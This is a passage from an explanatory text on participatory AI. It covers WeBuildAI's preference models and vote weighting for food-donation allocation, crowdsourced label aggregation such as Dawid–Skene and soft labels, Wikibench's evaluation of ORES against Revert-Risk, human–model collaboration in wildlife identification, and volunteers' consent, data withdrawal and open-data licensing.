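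The features came from an earlier study of what people connected with the charity considered fair. Lee and colleagues chose those that people had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed:

- travel time
- the size of the recipient organisation
- access to fresh food in the area it serves
- household income there
- the poverty rate there
- how long ago it last received a donation
- how many donations it had received in three months
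- whether the donated food was common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat

In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each time reading descriptions of two imaginary recipients and choosing which should get the food. Thirteen people later answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their models.

The software used these answers to estimate how much each feature mattered to that person. It gave each recipient the score u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, where each x is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and each β is its estimated weight for that person. Suppose a participant's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time. Recipient A, with values of 0.8 for poverty and 0.6 for travel time, scores 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Recipient B, with values of 0.4 and 0.1, scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the model ranks A slightly higher.

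People do not always answer consistently, so the model adds random variation to both scores. If the variation has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of choosing A is Φ((u(A) − u(B))/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is about 56% in this example, and would be about 92% if the scores differed by 2 points. Training adjusts the weights to fit the choices the person made.

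This kind of formula cannot express some reasonable preferences. If larger organisations get more points, the largest always gets the most, so a participant cannot use one weight to favour medium-sized organisations. Lee and colleagues therefore also let participants write their own rules, giving points to particular ranges of each feature.

*WeBuildAI* reports that fifteen people each built two models, one learned from their answers and one made of rules they wrote, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Fourteen of the fifteen answered 50 new questions as a test. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of their answers and the handwritten rules predicted 78%.

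Here too, people sometimes preferred the lower-scoring model. One participant, who worked for a recipient organisation, chose a handwritten rule that matched 76% of the test answers over a learned model that matched 90%. The participant thought policy should come from principles and did not trust answers given case by case, so predicting those answers more accurately was little help.

The method of asking could also change what people seemed to want. One staff member thought about daily operations and gave weight to travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but put more emphasis on income and poverty when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the learned model as more realistic. Another participant had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing rules that size should not matter. Participants were partly working out their preferences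 during the exercise, so the researchers could not simply collect existing ones.

### Combining the rankings

Once each person had a model, the system could apply all the models to every donation without asking anyone to vote again. Each model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using a method called Borda counting. With m possible recipients, a recipient gets m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, down to 0 for last place.

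Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. First place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0:

| Option | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority put A first. Everyone ranks B first or second, while two people rank A last. Whether this is a good result depends on whether the group wants the option that most people like best or one that nobody strongly dislikes. (Borda counting uses only the order of the options, so it cannot tell whether those two people hated A or thought it was almost as good as C.)

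The result can also depend on an option with no chance of winning. If C drops out, A beats B by 3 to 2, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In the charity's case, adding or removing a recipient organisation could change the order of two others. Lee and colleagues chose Borda counting because it is simple and works well when the rankings are only estimates of what people want. Participants liked that every option received a score, but some found it hard to think of an alternative.

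The group also discussed how much each person's vote should count, and all but one of those asked thought it should depend on the person's role. Averaging their suggestions gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The system then divided each group's share equally among its members. Because there were only three staff models, each counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's model and eight times as much as a donor's.

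Most participants thought staff deserved the largest share of the vote because they understood the whole operation, but this gave nearly half the vote to the organisation that already made the decisions. One volunteer was worried that staff gave less weight to poverty, income and food access than she did. She thought the combined algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less.

Staff also learned from the models that many volunteers gave other factors as much weight as short drives. They had assumed that short drives were volunteers' main concern, and one staff member wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained.

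### Replaying five months of donations

To test the result, the researchers ran all 23 models on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The algorithm chose among organisations that could take the food and were open at the right time. The paper compares its choices with those the dispatchers had made:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
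| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the half of organisations with the fewest donations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 68 | 42 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas, and slightly shortened the typical journey. Both fairness and travel had room to improve because the dispatchers had tended to choose organisations that came easily to mind, such as those they had used recently, rather than minimising distance.

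A more equal distribution was only part of the aim. Choosing recipients at random gave a more equal distribution than the algorithm did, with a Gini coefficient of 32, but random choice is not based on need.

These figures are good evidence for giving the dispatchers some kind of algorithm. They are much weaker evidence for the value of participation, because the researchers did not compare the result with an algorithm that experts had designed alone. A programmer who simply favoured nearby organisations in poor areas might have done as well. The participants did decide how much weight to give distance and need, and taking part gave them a reason to accept the balance. However, the replay could not test whether they would accept it, whether organisations would have taken the food, or whether volunteers would have agreed to the trips.

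When *WeBuildAI* was published in 2019, the algorithm was not yet in everyday use, and the paper describes field use as the next step. The researchers had built the algorithm into the charity's software, and participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. The software showed the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group had ranked them, then left the choice to a dispatcher.

Other researchers have since used the participants' choices. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) used models of 18 participants to test ways of inferring how a decision-maker balances different people's interests. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used 45 choices from each of 19 participants, with the original team's permission.

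### Choosing among the developers' options

Few participatory AI projects let people shape the model at all, so ORES and WeBuildAI both gave contributors an unusual amount of influence. But WeBuildAI's participants could only decide how much weight to give features that the researchers had selected. A participant could ignore poverty by giving it no points, but could not add a feature for how quickly an organisation hands out food. People in the earlier interviews had considered this important, but it was not on the final list.

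Robertson and Salehi (2020) raise a broader objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using the example of algorithms that assign students to schools. Families can rank the schools on offer, but their rankings cannot create another good school. Satisfying as many preferences as possible may therefore leave an unjust shortage of good schools in place, or even get in the way of fixing it. Robertson and Salehi still consider preferences useful, but want people to have more expressive and democratic ways to take part.

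The same limit applies to a system's objective. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, point out that designers usually set an allocation system's objective themselves. People then report which items they want, but cannot change whether the system aims, for example, to maximise total satisfaction or to help whoever is worst off.

Developers can partly answer this objection by asking people about the options before asking them to choose. Lee and colleagues took their features from interviews, and participants helped to decide how much each group's vote should count. The researchers also planned an online system where people could comment on the features, the groups represented and the measures of success. However, the researchers still decide which suggestions to accept, and they acknowledge that their own views may have influenced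 how they interpreted the interviews.

ORES is a stronger counterexample because its contributors changed the options themselves. Patrollers split one prediction target into two, a Portuguese editor wrote new features, and Basque editors had a feature removed. They could make these changes because the engineers kept revising the models after people had started using them. The Basque editors needed about a year of experience to notice their problem, so an interview before launch would probably have missed it.

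Contributors can also keep some decisions outside the model. Participants in the food project overwhelmingly wanted a human dispatcher to make the final choice. A staff member gave the example of knowing that people at one organisation love peaches and bake them into pies. Collecting data on every organisation's favourite fruit would not be worth it, but a dispatcher can use that knowledge when a crate of peaches arrives. However, dispatchers' habits had caused much of the original imbalance, and letting dispatchers overrule the algorithm could bring those habits back.

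Developers sometimes have good reasons to refuse a feature. Lee and colleagues left out organisations' addresses and types because these might suggest clients' race, sex or age and lead participants to rely on false assumptions. But a volunteer could also recognise from an address that a building has nowhere to unload. If developers explain why they left a feature out, contributors can suggest a safer way to record what they need, such as noting whether there is parking.

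## Combining volunteers' labels and testing models against them

Developers train a model on one set of labels and test it against another. When people label the same item differently, an aggregation rule determines which answer counts as correct. Any other answer then counts as an error, whether a person or a model gives it.

### Counting votes and weighing them

Majority vote takes the most common answer. If three volunteers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on about 90% of yes-or-no questions. If each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right on about 65%.

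Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, point out that a simple vote treats everyone as equally reliable. Suppose two volunteers who are right 60% of the time say an edit is damaging, and one who is right 90% of the time says it is not. If damaging and harmless edits are equally common, the odds start at 1. Each "yes" multiplies the odds that the edit is damaging by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the "no" multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth:

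1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/9 = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 are a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, so "yes" is probably wrong even though it has the majority. It would take six of the weaker volunteers, all saying "yes", to outweigh the stronger one. The result also depends on the starting odds, and if four in five edits in the batch were damaging, the same three answers would give a probability of one half.

This calculation requires an estimate of each volunteer's accuracy. A project can get one by including items that experts have already labelled, but many projects have few or no such items. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patients' medical records, where observers make different errors and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the answers and the observers' error rates together.

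For each volunteer m, the method keeps a table of probabilities, A_m(j, k), the chance that this person answers j when the truth is k. It also estimates d(k), the share of all items for which k is the true answer. If M volunteers give an item the answers j₁ to j_M, the probability that the truth is k is

P(k) = d(k) × A₁(j₁, k) × … × A_M(j_M, k) ÷ S

where S is the sum of the same product over every possible k. The calculation then goes in a loop:

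1. Start with a rough guess at each item's answer, such as the share of votes for each category.
2. Treat these guesses as provisional truth and work out each volunteer's table and the share of items in each category.
3. Use the formula to recalculate the probabilities for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers hardly change.

In step 2, uncertain items count as fractions. Suppose a volunteer labelled two edits damaging and a third harmless, and the current probabilities that these edits are damaging are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Together they count as 2.0 damaging edits, of which the volunteer correctly labelled 1.5, so the estimated chance that the volunteer will recognise a damaging edit is 75%.

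A table of how a volunteer labels each species gives more information than a single accuracy score. For example, if a volunteer recognises every rabbit but also calls half of all hares rabbits, their answer of "hare" is strong evidence, while "rabbit" is much weaker evidence.

However, the method has to estimate many error rates for each volunteer. With 22 species of bumblebee, each volunteer's table contains 462 of them, and many volunteers, like most of Gravity Spy's, label only a few images. Ibrahim and colleagues describe simpler versions that estimate one accuracy figure per person. They also warn that the loop can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess.

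In a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the Dawid–Skene method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The gain was about half as large without adversarial annotators. A cruder weighting system barely improved on majority vote because it raised almost all annotators, expert and mediocre, to the maximum weight.

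The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, as the method assumes. Real volunteers often learn from the same field guide, so they can make the same mistake. If most of them confuse the same two species, the method has no outside check on their labels and may rate the one person who can tell the species apart as unreliable.

### When people differ about values

A bumblebee's species is a matter of fact, so it makes sense to treat disagreement about it as error. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks, such as judging art or the sentiment of a text, may have no objective answer.

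Suppose ten people label remarks about autism. Seven flag a remark only if it contains an insult, while the other three also flag remarks that describe autism as a defect. A majority vote overrules the three on remarks that describe autism as a defect but contain no insult. The Dawid–Skene method also uses those disagreements to estimate how reliable the three are. It might estimate that each of the seven flags 80% of demeaning remarks and 5% of harmless ones, while each of the three flags 90% of demeaning remarks and 50% of harmless ones. A flag from one of the seven would then multiply the odds that a remark is demeaning by 16, and a flag from one of the three by only 1.8. The three would have little influence even on remarks that divided the other seven.

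This is the same arithmetic that favoured a correct minority over a careless majority in the example with the damaging edit, but here it counts labels that reflect a minority's standards as false alarms. That is hard to defend if the three are the autistic members of the group. Groups can try to agree on a shared scheme through discussion, as Gao's team did with its tactical consensus, but some disagreements will remain.

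A dataset can instead keep the full spread of answers. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes the simplest way to do this, a "soft label" made of the share of votes for each category. If seven people in ten call a remark demeaning, its label is 0.7 demeaning and 0.3 harmless. A model that gives "demeaning" a probability of p then has a training loss of

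−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest, at about 0.61, when p is 0.7, and more than doubles to 1.39 when p is 0.99. Training therefore discourages the model from being certain where people were divided.

Projects can also mix the two approaches. *EmoS* (2026), an emotion-recognition dataset, uses the Dawid–Skene method for a task with seven basic emotions and one answer per item. For a finer set of emotions with less clear-cut meanings, it keeps the spread of answers.

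Keeping the full spread of labels still leaves open whose views it represents, because the shares depend on who happened to label the item. With three labellers, a view held by one person in ten will usually be missing. A seven-to-three split also looks the same whether three people were careless, the remark was ambiguous, or the group disagreed on principle. A moderation tool must either remove a post or leave it up. If it removes any post that more than half of the labellers objected to, the minority is overruled just as it would be in a vote, although people who can see the shares can argue for a different threshold.

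### Wikibench: labels that editors discuss

Wiki Labels, the tool that supplied labels for ORES, gave each edit to only one Wikipedia editor, so nobody could tell whether other editors would have agreed. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight Wikipedians about this and then built a tool that lets editors assemble a test set together.

Patrollers use Wikibench from the page where they already review edits. They choose which edits to add and record whether each one is damaging and whether its author meant well. They can also mark their confidence as low or leave a note. Only the patroller who gave an individual label can change it.

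Each edit also has a primary label, meant to represent the consensus. It starts as a copy of the first individual label, and any editor can change it. Wikibench then notifies the people who labelled the edit earlier, and they can discuss it on a linked page. The software never sets the primary label by majority vote, because Wikipedia has a principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

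Twelve editors of English Wikipedia tried the tool for a week. Kuo and colleagues asked each editor for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and offered them $150 each, which some declined. Everyone exceeded the minimum number of labels, and half contributed more than three times the minimum. Together they labelled 757 edits.

Some discussions brought out knowledge that one labeller lacked. An editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with an edit that added a picture to an article about a Southeast Asian coffee. An editor in Singapore had noted that the picture contained a company logo and so broke copyright rules, and the first editor changed their mind and called the edit damaging.

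The group changed its definitions after another discussion, about an edit that added links to a passage already full of them. Some participants thought the edit was damaging because it made the passage harder to read, while others thought it was merely unhelpful. Under the original definition, participants judged only whether an edit caused damage. The group replaced this with a comparison of the article before and after the edit, and made "not damaging" the default if the edit made no difference. They also made good faith the default unless there was a concrete reason for suspicion.

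Participants also decided what belonged in the dataset. After finding that administrators had hidden some of the labelled edits from public view, they removed those edits so that anyone could inspect the whole test set. They also wrote a statement warning that the edits were not a representative sample of English Wikipedia and that any other use on the site would need a strong consensus.

Wikibench stores each person's label and confidence, so it can separate some of the cases that a soft label combines. Disagreement suggests that an edit is ambiguous if the editors are unsure, and that the editors hold different standards if they are confident. In one such case, an edit had split a link in two. Some participants said that this broke the style guide, and others replied that the guide was not compulsory and the new version was easier to read.

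The primary labels did not always represent a consensus. Only 57% of the edits had labels from two or more people, so the primary label for each of the others was one editor's opinion. Labels were also public, and one participant worried that less established editors would follow prominent ones. Wiki Labels had avoided that problem by having labellers work separately.

To check the labels, Kuo and colleagues had the participants use Wikibench to relabel 90 edits that already had labels from Wiki Labels. The two sets of labels differed for 33 edits, on damage, intent or both. Five other Wikipedians then labelled and discussed those 33 edits on ordinary Wikipedia pages, without seeing the earlier labels. Their conclusions matched the labels from Wikibench more often than the labels from Wiki Labels.

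This is modest but useful evidence that discussion produces labels that other editors would accept. The five had wanted to join the original study, so they may have been unusually keen on discussion. A different five might have reached different conclusions. The check covered only edits on which the two tools disagreed, so it could not detect mistakes that both had made.

### Two tests, two winners

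Kuo and colleagues then used the 757 edits to compare the ORES models, which editors had helped design and correct, with their successor, Revert-Risk. They measured each model's area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of damaging edits a model catches against the share of harmless edits it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging changes.

AUC is also the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen damaging edit higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. If two damaging edits score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the model ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

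ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. Wikimedia's own documentation had reported the opposite, that Revert-Risk outperformed ORES "in almost all scenarios".

Both results can be right because the tests measured different things. Wikimedia had tested how well the models predicted which edits other people would undo, while Kuo and colleagues tested how well they identified edits that patrollers considered damaging. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's attempts to remove vandalism. Revert-Risk rated the editor's repair as likely to be reverted, and somebody did revert it, so the model was correct by Wikimedia's test. The Wikibench participants and ORES both treated the repair as harmless. A patroller who relied on Revert-Risk might have helped the vandal by undoing the repair.

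The reversal probably isn't due to luck in which edits were sampled. By a standard approximation, that sampling gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.015, which is small compared with a gap of 0.05. However, this calculation takes the labels as given, and they came from 12 people who had volunteered for a study about AI evaluation.

The choice of edits matters more. Participants labelled 61% of them damaging, compared with under 4% in the earlier ORES test set. AUC doesn't depend directly on that proportion, but it depends on which harmless edits a model has to distinguish from the damaging ones. Patrollers tend to open edits that already look suspicious, and a model could do worse on those than on routine edits.

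The test also favoured ORES, because its damage model was trained on editors' answers to much the same question as editors answered in Wikibench, whereas Revert-Risk was trained on reverts. Wikimedia's test favoured Revert-Risk in the same way. The advantage Wikibench gave ORES is hardly a problem for patrollers, though, because they need a tool that recognises damage.

Aaron Halfaker, who led the development of ORES, co-wrote the Wikibench study, so readers have reason to want an independent comparison. The dataset is public, so others can repeat the test.

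In September 2023, before the study came out, Halfaker mentioned early results on a Wikimedia mailing list and asked whether the community had discussed the change. Luca Toscano replied for Wikimedia that people who had moved their tools to Revert-Risk were very happy with it, and that nobody had asked to switch back. Most of the older models had been trained on data that was years old, and a small team could not keep hundreds of them up to date. Chris, also replying for the team, added that years of work on separate models had covered only about 33 of some 330 wikis. Wikimedia was willing in principle to host models that communities built themselves.

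The argument about coverage is weaker for English Wikipedia, which had both models, though Wikibench does not refute it. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of quality, because the people who had moved their tools were developers, and a newcomer whose edit is reverted after a high score may never learn that a model was involved.

Later work on another Wikimedia site found no such reversal. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) tested a new vandalism model for Wikidata, a database of facts that supplies Wikipedia. The model outperformed ORES both when the researchers used the community's past behaviour as the answer key and on 755 edits that an experienced editor had labelled by hand. This does not overturn the result for English Wikipedia, because the study tested a different model on a different site and relied on one person's judgement for the hand labels.

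An older comparison shows how much a model's score can depend on whose edits it is tested on. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) compared ORES with researchers' own labels for edits from several groups, including people using Tor, software that hides a user's location. Halfaker and Geiger explain that the researchers had ORES score Tor users' edits as though newly registered editors had made them, so that it would not penalise them simply for being anonymous. ORES's AUC was 0.81 for unregistered editors, 0.76 for Tor users, 0.70 for people making their first edit and 0.66 for registered editors. A single figure such as 0.84 can hide differences between groups that are larger than the gap between the two models.

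*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) describes a tool that editors could use to look for such differences themselves. It draws on 35.6 million edits from 2019 and picks out those where ORES's prediction didn't match what the community did. Either ORES predicted damage and nobody reverted the edit within a year, or ORES predicted the edit was harmless and somebody reverted it. An editor can narrow the list to, say, newcomers' edits, label a batch, and see how often ORES was wrong.

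Levonian and colleagues' tool helps people who have noticed one bad score find evidence of a pattern. It finds errors much faster than random sampling would, but it can't measure overall accuracy because it leaves out every edit on which ORES and the community made the same mistake. They presented the tool before they had any audit results.

### Letting a model share the work

In many projects, models also help produce the volunteers' labels, as well as being tested against them. Fortson and colleagues describe wildlife projects in which a model removes pictures with no animal in them, or adds a vote on the species, weighted by its confidence. In astronomy, Galaxy Zoo has used a model that learns which images most need a human opinion.

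Sending people only the difficult images saves them a lot of work, but it leaves the model's high-confidence mistakes unchecked. If Gravity Spy's volunteers had seen only uncertain cases, they might have taken longer to notice the Crown glitches that the model labelled Scattered Light with high confidence. Projects can reduce this risk by also showing people a random sample of the other images.

Another option is to accept an answer only when people and the model agree. Sharpe, Hill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data*, using 4,849 short sequences of photographs from MammalWeb, a British wildlife project. Some labels came from MammalWeb's registered volunteers and others from anonymous visitors using touch screens at a museum in Newcastle. The model alone was right 78% of the time.

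| Human answer | Accuracy without the model | Accuracy when the model agreed | Sequences on which they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 95% | 96% | 3,676 |
| Registered volunteers' consensus | 97% | 97% | 3,321 |
| Anonymous visitors' consensus | 71% | 98% | 1,713 |

The visitors gained most. When two mediocre sources agree, their shared answer can be very reliable, provided they make different mistakes. If the visitors and the model made errors independently, and each spread its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, they would both be right on 55% of sequences and give the same wrong answer on only 0.6%. About 99% of the answers they agreed on would be correct, close to what Sharpe and colleagues found.

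But the 98% applies to only about a third of the sequences. Somebody still has to identify the animals in the rest, which will not be a random selection. For instance, the model had not been trained to recognise brown hares or stoats, so its label could never match a correct identification of either. A project that counted only the sequences where the labels matched would record no hares or stoats.

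The registered volunteers hardly needed the model's help to be accurate. The model mainly saved them time, since a project could accept one volunteer's answer with the model's support instead of waiting for several more. A consensus among registered volunteers needed six votes to have a better than 95% chance of being right, while one among anonymous visitors needed twelve, so counting all votes equally would have wasted information.

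### Identifying bumblebees with a model's suggestions

Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, let people and a model influence each other before either gave a final answer. Volunteers on a British training site saw a photograph of a bumblebee, a list of 22 species, and the model's three most likely answers with tips for telling them apart. They could also select features they saw in the photograph, such as the order of the stripes. The software then removed species without those features and showed the model's three most likely answers from those left. Volunteers could submit any species, including one the software had ruled out.

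The site had two sets of photographs. The easy one mostly showed common species, while the difficult one covered 21 of the 22 species, including very rare ones:

| | Easy set | Difficult set |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49 | 35 |
| Volunteers without suggestions | 64% | 47% |
| Model alone | 59% | 45% |
| Volunteers after seeing suggestions | 68% | 59% |
| Model after using the volunteer's answer | 77% | 50% |

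Volunteers and the model each improved the other's results, but on different photographs. On easy photographs, the best result came from using the volunteer's answer to narrow the model's options and then accepting the model's choice. On difficult ones, volunteers did better when they made the final decision, perhaps because the model had been trained on few examples of rare species.

A project still needs one answer per photograph, so Sharma and colleagues combined the two with Bayes' rule. For each species H, they calculated

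odds(H) = prior odds × L(volunteer) × L(model)

where the prior odds reflect how common the species is in the data. Each L is the chance of getting that answer if the species is H, divided by the chance of getting it if the species is something else. Unlike Dawid and Skene, they had experts' identifications to estimate these chances from.

Suppose a species appears in 10% of photographs, so its prior odds are 1 to 9. Volunteers label the species as present in 60% of the photographs that show it and 5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 12. The corresponding figures for the model are 40% and 4%, a likelihood ratio of 10. If both label it as present, the odds that it is there are 1/9 × 12 × 10, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

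Across both sets, this rule was right 66% of the time, more often than either the volunteers' or the model's final answers. It also showed which identifications were uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues set aside photographs for which no species had a probability above 50%, 92% of the photographs remained, and the rule identified 70% of those correctly.

### Do people defer to the model?

Multiplying the two L values assumes that the model's and the volunteer's answers are independent, which they are not if the volunteer has just seen the model's suggestions. In the example above, the model's answer alone would give odds of 10 to 9, a probability of 53%. If the volunteer just accepted it, the volunteer's answer would add no information, but the formula would still raise the probability to 93%. MammalWeb's agreement rule would also lose its value if people copied the model.

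Sharma and colleagues' results give some evidence that volunteers did not accept the model's bad suggestions on a large scale, which should have lowered their accuracy. For photographs where the model's original three suggestions were all wrong, volunteers using the AI interface scored 41% on the easy set, against 35% for those without it. Both groups scored 59% on the difficult set. Accuracy may have held up because volunteers could get better suggestions by selecting features.

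That evidence is weak. Only 18 photographs had suggestions that were all wrong. An average can also stay the same if some people accept the model's mistakes while others correct them. The AI version replaced the old one in 2020, so volunteers weren't randomly assigned to the two versions. Later users may have been better at identifying bees, which would also make the gains in the table look larger than they were.

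The model also dates from 2020, and was right on about half of the photographs in its main test. Volunteers who practised on the site learned the correct answer after each attempt, so they could see that the model's suggestions were often wrong. They would have less reason to doubt a model that was right 95% of the time, and might miss its errors.

Relying on suggestions could also leave people less skilled. Fortson and colleagues report that novice birdwatchers learned less when they used Merlin, an app that uses AI to help identify birds. They contrast this with Gravity Spy, where the model gives volunteers harder images as they improve. They also cite a study in which Galaxy Zoo volunteers preferred, by a wide margin, to work alongside a machine, so removing the model would not suit everyone.

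A project could ask volunteers for their own answer before showing them the model's, and store both. It could then treat the unassisted answer as separate evidence when applying Bayes' rule. It could also measure how often volunteers changed a right answer to a wrong one, and whether their first answers improved with practice. This would add a step for every photograph, and volunteers on Sharma and colleagues' site spent only about half a minute on each.

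## Consent, credit, payment and the power to refuse

Once volunteers submit a label, they lose most of their control over it. On Zooniverse, they cannot edit a classification after submitting it. Under Zooniverse's user agreement, they still own it and may reuse it as they like, but they give Zooniverse and its collaborators a permanent, free licence to use it, publish it and pass the same rights on to others. Anyone who objects to these terms cannot take part.

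Zooniverse wants such broad permission so that it does not have to ask every past contributor again when laws change. With millions of registered volunteers, asking them all again would be close to impossible. The drawback is that volunteers agree to uses nobody has thought of yet and have to trust Zooniverse to choose them well.

Volunteers' main choice is therefore which project to join, but the project's plans can change after they start. In its guidance for research teams, Zooniverse generally allows uses of the data that a team had not anticipated, including AI, as long as the team reports them on its results page. A volunteer could join a galaxy project because it used no machine learning and find out two years later that their answers had trained a model.

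Volunteers have more control over credit. They can give Zooniverse their real names for research teams to use in publications, or go by a user name, as EcceruElme did.

Volunteers do not decide when a project ends, but Zooniverse's policies protect some of what they contributed. The images should normally stay available, so that people can make sense of the classifications and discussions. If a team has to take its images down, it must leave an archive page with links to the results and any publications.

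### Withdrawing before and after training

Removing a label is easy before anyone trains a model on it. If nine people have classified a photograph and one withdraws, the software deletes one row and recounts the other eight labels. Simple statistics are also easy to correct. If the average of n numbers is m, the average without the number x is (nm − x)/(n − 1). For example, removing a 9 from ten numbers that average 6 leaves an average of 51/9, or about 5.7.

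Neural networks have no such shortcut. During training, a network sees the data in batches and adjusts its parameters, θ, after each one:

θ(new) = θ(old) − ηg

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the error on that batch changes with each parameter, and η is the step size. Suppose a withdrawn recording was in batch 100. Reversing that step would not remove the recording's influence, because the gradient for batch 101 depended on the parameters that batch 100 produced, and so on to the end of training.

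The surest way to remove a recording's influence is to retrain the model without it. This may take little computing for a bumblebee classifier but an enormous amount for a large language model. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into parts, training a model on each and combining their predictions, so that only one model has to be retrained after a withdrawal. This saves less computing as withdrawals accumulate. With 20 parts, 20 withdrawals spread at random would affect 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13, of the models on average. Each model also learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. Other methods adjust the trained model to imitate retraining, but it is hard to prove that they remove all of the recording's influence.

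A project can delete a recording or a released model from its own servers, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Wildlife Insights, a platform for camera-trap photographs, lets contributors keep ownership of their images and remove them later. This gives them more control than Zooniverse's volunteers have, though it doesn't extend to copies that others have already downloaded.

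A person may have good reason to withdraw a recording even if it hardly affects the model, for instance because they object to what the model is for. Retraining a large model for a single withdrawal can look wasteful, since one person's data usually makes little difference to it. Each person's data matters more in small collections, such as Common Voice's ten hours of Mbum from seven speakers.

Zooniverse tells volunteers that it generally cannot remove their personal data completely because of how it archives data, though it invites anyone with a specific concern to get in touch. Its agreement has no separate rule for trained models. Projects could at least tell contributors when training will start and let them withdraw before then.

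### Open data or community control

Projects that Zooniverse promotes to its volunteers must make their classifications public, normally within two years of launch. The delay gives researchers time to publish first. After that, they can't keep the volunteers' work to themselves, and other scientists can check the results or use the data for something new. Zooniverse also says that data is less likely to be lost if several people hold copies.

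The drawback of releasing data openly is that Zooniverse, by its own account, has little control over how the data is used afterwards. Some teams attach a licence, such as one that forbids commercial use, or share data only on request. A licence works only if people obey it, and sharing on request requires someone to answer the requests. Zooniverse must approve any exception to the open-data rule in writing before launch, and volunteers must see a notice about the exception for as long as the project runs.

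Burgess and Blickhan report that volunteers worried that companies can now collect open data on a new scale for their private models. Zooniverse's workshop on the subject considered licences and "preference signals", which are statements of how the people behind a dataset want it to be used. Zooniverse kept its existing rule because the problem extends far beyond its own site. Its survey question offered only open or closed data, so the results could not show how many volunteers would have preferred something in between.

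In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, so that it could build a speech recogniser. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech in ten days.

Te Hiku releases data under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori principle of guardianship. It regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. Anyone who wants the data has to ask, and Te Hiku agrees only if they will respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. A company therefore can't take the recordings without permission, build a product and sell it to the people who made the recordings.

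Te Hiku's licence makes its data harder to reuse. A student who wants to test a new speech model can download Common Voice in an afternoon, but would have to apply to Te Hiku for its recordings and might be refused. Other researchers will find it harder to check Te Hiku's results or combine its recordings with other collections. The licence also gives control to an institution acting for the community, so a speaker who disagrees with one of its decisions may be unable to block it.

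The licence also cannot protect Māori speech that is available elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on web audio that included Māori, and Te Hiku's language-technology team publicly criticised this.

Cooper et al. (2021) argue that open data in citizen science raises questions of respect for volunteers, including who decides how the data is governed and who benefits from its reuse. Zooniverse's rule suits galaxy classifications well, because they reveal little about the people who made them and become more useful as more scientists use them. Te Hiku has a stronger case for restricting access, since its recordings contain people's voices and a language that others could profit from.

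### Unpaid work and "participation-washing"

Contributors can lack control even when a project calls itself participatory. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* of "participation-washing", in which talk of participation hides exploitation or gives cover to decisions already made. They distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

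Participation as work includes labelling images for a wage, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and letting a map application track your journey. This work improves AI systems, often without people's knowledge, and the systems' owners profit from it. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out, and offering to pay those who agree.

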